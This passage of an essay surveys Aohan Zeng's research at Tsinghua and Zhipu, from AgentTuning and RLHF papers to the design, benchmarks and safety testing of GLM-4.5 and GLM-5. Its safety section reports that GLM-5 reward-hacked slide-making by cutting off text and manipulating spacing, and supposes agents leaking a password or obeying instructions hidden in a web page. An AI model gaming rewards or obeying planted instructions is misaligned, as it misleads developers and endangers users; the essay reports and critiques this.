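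On six kinds of task that were not in the training data, the 70-billion-parameter model's combined score rose from 0.51 to 1.40, close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. Its general abilities stayed about the same. But the two smaller models did about as well on these tasks when they trained on ordinary conversations alone (0.64 compared with 0.67 with agent data for the smallest, and 0.81 compared with 0.78 for the other). So the evidence that agent training carries over to new tasks comes from a single model size. In the conference slides *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang presents AgentTuning as part of the work behind GLM-4 All Tools, which became the family's own agent model three months after the paper.

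Zeng's internship at Zhipu had probably ended by late 2023. *AgentTuning*, from October 2023, lists Zeng under both Tsinghua and Zhipu, and its author notes name three other people as interns but not Zeng. The speech papers also give Zeng both affiliations without an intern note.

Tsinghua email addresses on the papers end in two digits that seem to stand for a year of enrolment. Du's are 20, and Du began a doctorate in 2020. Liu's changed from 20 in 2023 to 24 in 2024, which would fit finishing an undergraduate degree and starting a graduate one. Zeng's are 22 throughout, so my best guess is that Zeng started a graduate degree in 2022 and was still enrolled in late 2024.

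### Loss and emergent abilities

Du and Zeng also worked together on a more theoretical question, how to define emergent abilities in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. That definition became harder to defend when small models with more or better training data began to outperform much larger ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes using pre-training loss instead of size. Its authors are, in order, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang.

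The team trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. It tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or small ones that had trained for longer. On eight datasets the scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and maths problems, every model was at the level of guessing until its loss reached about 2.2, and only then began to improve. If $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the threshold, performance above guessing is

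$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f(L)$ rises as the loss falls.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such jumps are an illusion caused by all-or-nothing scoring, because a model's score can stay at zero while the model gets steadily closer to the right answer. To check this, Du's team also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct exam answer, which can rise gradually. That probability also stayed flat until the threshold. This is good evidence against the illusion theory for these exams, though another measure might still show earlier progress.

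The figure of 2.2 doesn't transfer to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds may not exist at larger scales.

### What "alignment" meant in the RLHF papers

Zhenyu Hou led the work on RLHF, and Zeng is listed less prominently on those papers. Zeng is sixth of 11 authors on *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), by Hou, Niu and colleagues, and fifth of ten on *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), by Hou, Du and colleagues. Du, Dong and Tang are on both papers.

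In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, alignment means giving answers that people prefer. Annotators saw two answers to the same request and chose the better one, considering both helpfulness and safety. The team used about 222,000 such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the other, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

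The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely while discouraging large departures from the original model. The team subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same request from each answer's score, because scores for different kinds of request, such as poems and maths problems, were not comparable.

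Human judges compared a 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM before and after RLHF on 400 Chinese requests. They preferred the new version 30% of the time and the old one 15%, and called the rest ties. The gains were large in creative writing and negligible in maths. The reward model agreed with people only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As side effects of RLHF, the model sometimes failed to identify itself as ChatGLM, and its answers grew about a quarter longer. Safety was one of the annotators' criteria, but Hou and colleagues report no separate safety results, so the paper doesn't show whether the answers became safer.

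*Does RLHF Scale?* examines whether more computing power makes the method work better. The emphasis shifts from preferences to reasoning, and many rewards depend on whether a maths or programming answer is correct. The team trained more than 20 models, varying their size, the size of the reward model and the number of answers per request. With a nine-billion-parameter model and four answers per request, the average score over five tests rose from 50.7 to 52.3. Going from one answer to four helped most, and 16 added little. Larger models gained less than smaller ones when the reward model stayed the same.

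As training went on, rewards kept rising but test scores hardly moved. Hou and colleagues suspect that the reward model is inaccurate or that the training method uses it poorly. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by other researchers, reports a similar problem with data: performance fell when they raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%.

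## Tech lead of GLM-4.5 and GLM-5: role lists and public statements

Zeng has a more senior title in the reports on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 than in any earlier paper, but neither shows which parts of the work Zeng directed. *GLM-4.5*, from August 2025, names four tech leads: Zeng, Xin Lv, Qinkai Zheng and Zhenyu Hou. *GLM-5*, from February 2026, names seven: the same four plus Zhengxiao Du, Bin Chen and Da Yin. Jie Tang is an adviser on both.

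The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports list other contributors alphabetically by first name, but not the tech leads, and Zeng comes first among the leads in both. That could reflect a larger role, though the teams don't explain the order. As with the ChatGLM report, the order also affects citations. A later paper by colleagues cites the GLM-5 report, which lists more than 180 contributors, as "Zeng et al. (2026)".

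"Tech lead" seems to describe a role on one project more than a rank in the company. Du's homepage lists Du as tech lead at Zhipu from January 2023, yet Du is a core contributor on GLM-4.5 and a tech lead only on GLM-5. Chen and Yin also went from core contributor to tech lead between the two reports. Xiao Liu, who led the GLM-130B student team with Zeng, is on neither list.

### What the teams built

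GLM-4.5 was the first mixture-of-experts model in the GLM family, four years after Zeng co-wrote FastMoE, and GLM-5 kept the design.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Experts to choose from in a layer | 160 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Training tokens before post-training | 23 trillion | 28.5 trillion |
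| Longest training passage, in tokens | about 131,000 | about 203,000 |

GLM-5 is therefore more than twice the size of GLM-4.5 but uses only a quarter more parameters for each token.

Pre-training used passages of about 4,000 tokens. GLM-4.5's team started mainly with web pages and then raised the share of code, maths and science. In the next phase, called mid-training, the passages became longer and more specialised. The team joined files from the same software project, along with bug reports and their fixes, and later added records of agents carrying out tasks. GLM-5's mid-training used about 1.55 trillion tokens, and the longest passages grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

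For post-training, GLM-4.5's team trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then trained a single model on millions of their answers. GLM-5's team instead trained one model in stages, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning for reasoning, followed by agent tasks and general use.

The drawback of a sequence is that later stages can damage skills from earlier ones. GLM-5's team therefore added a final stage in which saved copies from earlier stages act as teachers. For each token $y_t$ that the model writes, the learning signal is

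$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y_t)},$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the teacher or the model gives to that token. If the teacher gives it 60% and the model 30%, the signal is about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the signal is about −1.10, and training makes it less likely.

### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, each token draws on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. GLM-5 reduces this computation with a method from DeepSeek, a rival Chinese company. In each layer, a small component called the indexer scores all the earlier tokens for relevance. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about 1% of the earlier tokens at the end of a 200,000-token text.

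*GLM-5* describes how the team added this to a model that already had ordinary attention. They warmed up the indexer for 1,000 steps, then trained the model on another 20 billion tokens to adapt it to the new method. DeepSeek had used about 944 billion tokens. The team estimates that the change reduces attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

The team also calls the method "lossless by construction", which I think is too strong, since the model skips most of a long text at each step. The team's own results at 128,000 tokens were mixed. In question answering, the score on the SQuAD test rose from 79.7 to 86.0, but the score on HotpotQA fell from 66.3 to 63.0.

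The fastest routines for picking the top 2,048 tokens also caused a problem in reinforcement learning, because they did not always pick the same tokens for the same input. The copy of the model that generated answers and the copy that was trained on them could therefore use different parts of the text. Performance collapsed after a few training steps, so the team switched to a slower routine that always picks the same tokens.

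The indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. Zeng is sixth of eight authors on *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, March 2026), a paper about reducing this computation. The paper reports that neighbouring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so most layers can reuse an earlier layer's selection. One version of the method starts with an indexer in every layer and repeatedly removes the one that matters least to the model's predictions.

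Removing three-quarters of the indexers from a 30-billion-parameter model cut the time to process a 200,000-token text from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds, with almost no loss of quality. In early tests on GLM-5, removing half the indexers made the model about 1.2 times as fast. The first two authors, Yushi Bai and Qian Dong, did the work as interns at Z.ai. Zeng's place in the author list suggests he had a supporting role.

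### Reinforcement learning for agents

Both models learned agent tasks by attempting them. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. Suppose one of four attempts at fixing a bug passes the tests and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a signal of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four fail, every signal is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

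The choice of problems therefore matters. In reasoning experiments for *GLM-4.5*, the team trained a smaller model and switched partway through to very hard problems, which the model failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Its scores kept improving, while those of a version that stayed with moderately hard problems levelled off.

Agent tasks add a practical difficulty, because some attempts take much longer than others. If every processor has to wait for the slowest attempt, many of them stand idle. GLM-4.5's team had already dealt with this by letting attempts and training run at the same time, known as asynchronous training. GLM-5's team developed the system further, and it works roughly as follows:

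1. One group of processors generates attempts continuously, with more than 1,000 in progress at once. Another group does the training.
2. When enough attempts have finished, the system sends them to the training group, which updates the model.
3. After a set number of updates, the training group sends the new parameters back to the group generating attempts.
4. The system filters out attempts, or parts of them, that come from versions of the model that are too old.

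The last step is necessary because the model can change several times during one long attempt. For each token $a_t$, the system calculates

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_t)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a_t)},$$

which compares the probability that the current model gives the token with the probability it had when the model wrote it. Training ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a fixed range. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token whose probability has gone from 50% to 55% has a ratio of 1.1 and still counts. One that has gone from 50% to 80% has a ratio of 1.6 and does not.

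The system also drops whole attempts that began too many model versions ago and attempts that failed because the test environment crashed. It stores the exact tokens the model produced, because splitting the finished text into tokens again can give a slightly different result, and the reward would then go to choices the model never made.

For the coding tasks, GLM-5's team built more than 10,000 test environments from real software problems in nine programming languages. The team also generated thousands of command-line tasks for agents, along with search questions that require evidence from several web pages.

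Comparing several attempts at the same task still fits this system awkwardly. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a single attempt per task instead. A separate value model estimates how well an attempt is likely to go, and training compares the result with that estimate. Zhipu used the method to train GLM-5.2. Hou was a tech lead alongside Zeng on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, but Zeng is not one of the paper's four authors.

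### Results in 2025 and 2026

GLM-4.5 ranked third on average across 12 tests among the models its team compared in July 2025. It solved 64.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 70.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 48.6% for GPT-4.1. On 52 coding tasks judged by people, GLM-4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on 40% and lost on 50%.

The table compares GLM-5 with its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and two leading models from other companies. The figures date from early 2026, and all but those in the last row are percentages.

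| Test | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| SWE-rebench (newer software issues) | 42.1 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.2 | 41.0 | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches), with help managing long histories | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 65.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 30.5 | 24.8 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
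| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance of a simulated business) | $4,432 | $2,377 | $4,967 | $3,591 |

GLM-5 was clearly competitive, especially at searching the web, but its software results are less convincing. SWE-bench Verified is an old public test, so models may have seen similar material in training. SWE-rebench uses fresh problems to avoid this, and there GLM-5's lead over GLM-4.7 shrinks from 4 points to 0.8, which is within the margin of error. With five attempts per problem, GLM-5 did worse, solving 50.0% at least once compared with 56.3% for GLM-4.7. *GLM-5* presents these results as evidence that the model generalises well to new software problems, but I think they are weak evidence of improvement over GLM-4.7.

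GLM-5 also struggled with long chains of dependent tasks, where an early mistake can break later work. It completed 52.3% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.6%.

Before officially releasing GLM-5, the team put it on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, under the name Pony Alpha. By the team's preliminary count, a quarter of users guessed that it was a new Claude model, and about 45% correctly guessed GLM-5.

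### Safety tests

GLM-4.5's team tested the model on SafetyBench, as GLM-4's team had. The full test has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Two of the model's advisers, Tang and Minlie Huang, are among SafetyBench's authors.

| Category | GLM-4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 94.3 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Illegal activities | 91.0 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
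| Mental health | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Offensiveness | 83.0 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 85.3 |
| Physical health | 96.7 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Privacy and property | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| Unfairness and bias | 77.4 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| Average | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.7 |

*GLM-4.5* identifies unfairness and bias, the model's lowest score, as the area that needs improvement. But every model in the table scored lowest there, and GLM-4.5 ranked second of the seven the team tested. Offensiveness looks like the bigger relative weakness, since GLM-4.5 ranked sixth in that category.

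These scores are weak evidence of how safely the model behaves as an agent. A multiple-choice question signals that there is something to judge and lists the safe answer, whereas an agent has to notice the danger itself, often in the middle of a long task. A model might correctly answer that one shouldn't share passwords, then upload a settings file containing one because that was the quickest way to finish the job. It might also follow harmful instructions hidden in a web page. The test also doesn't measure whether the model would refuse to help a user commit a crime.

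Training for agent tasks could even widen the gap between what a model recognises as safe and what it does. GLM-4.5's agent training rewarded correct final answers and code that passed tests, and penalised badly formatted tool calls. As described, these rewards don't penalise a harmful shortcut that still produces the right result. Safety did count in a different part of the training, where annotators compared the model's answers to general requests.

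*GLM-5* contains no safety evaluation, not even a repeat of SafetyBench, though the team may have run tests without publishing them. The paper's stated goals for general reinforcement learning are correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, and "alignment" there refers mainly to a natural, human style of writing.

The omission matters more because GLM-5 was much better than its predecessor at a potentially dangerous skill. It scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests agents on real software vulnerabilities, compared with 23.5% for GLM-4.7 and 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. The team reports GLM-5's score as a coding result and does not discuss whether attackers could use the skill.

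The report includes one example of unwanted behaviour. When the team rewarded the model for making presentation slides that fitted the page, it sometimes cut off text that was too long or manipulated the spacing. This is known as reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. The team closed the loopholes by changing the software that displays and measures the slides. The consequences were minor, but SafetyBench would not have revealed the problem.

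As the software developer Simon Willison noted in a post on *GLM-4.5*, the model came out under the MIT licence. This offers less protection than GLM-130B's licence because it doesn't include the earlier requirement that applicants promise not to use the model for harm.

### Zeng's present role and public statements

The GLM-5 report of February 2026 is the latest source confirming Zeng as a tech lead. The latest dated evidence of Zeng's affiliation comes from a month later, when Bai and colleagues listed Zeng under both Tsinghua and Z.ai. They marked two other authors as interns, but not Zeng. Zeng's Hugging Face profile is less useful here because its list of 19 papers stops at the GLM-4.5 report.

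Zhipu has released several models since then. GLM-5.2, out by the end of July, can take in up to a million tokens at once, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). GLM-5.3, out by late August, tied with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for first place among open models, according to KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI*.

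GLM-5.4 followed in late November. Willison (2026) quotes Z.ai's description of it as the company's first "loop transformer", a model that runs the same group of layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Zeng may well have worked on some or all of these models, but there is no confirmation that Zeng was a tech lead on any of them or still holds the role.

Zeng's own views are even harder to establish. Neither the technical reports nor the Hugging Face profile includes a personal statement by Zeng on open weights, safety, risk or governance. Zeng may have answered questions in Z.ai's 2025 session on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers, but this is unconfirmed.
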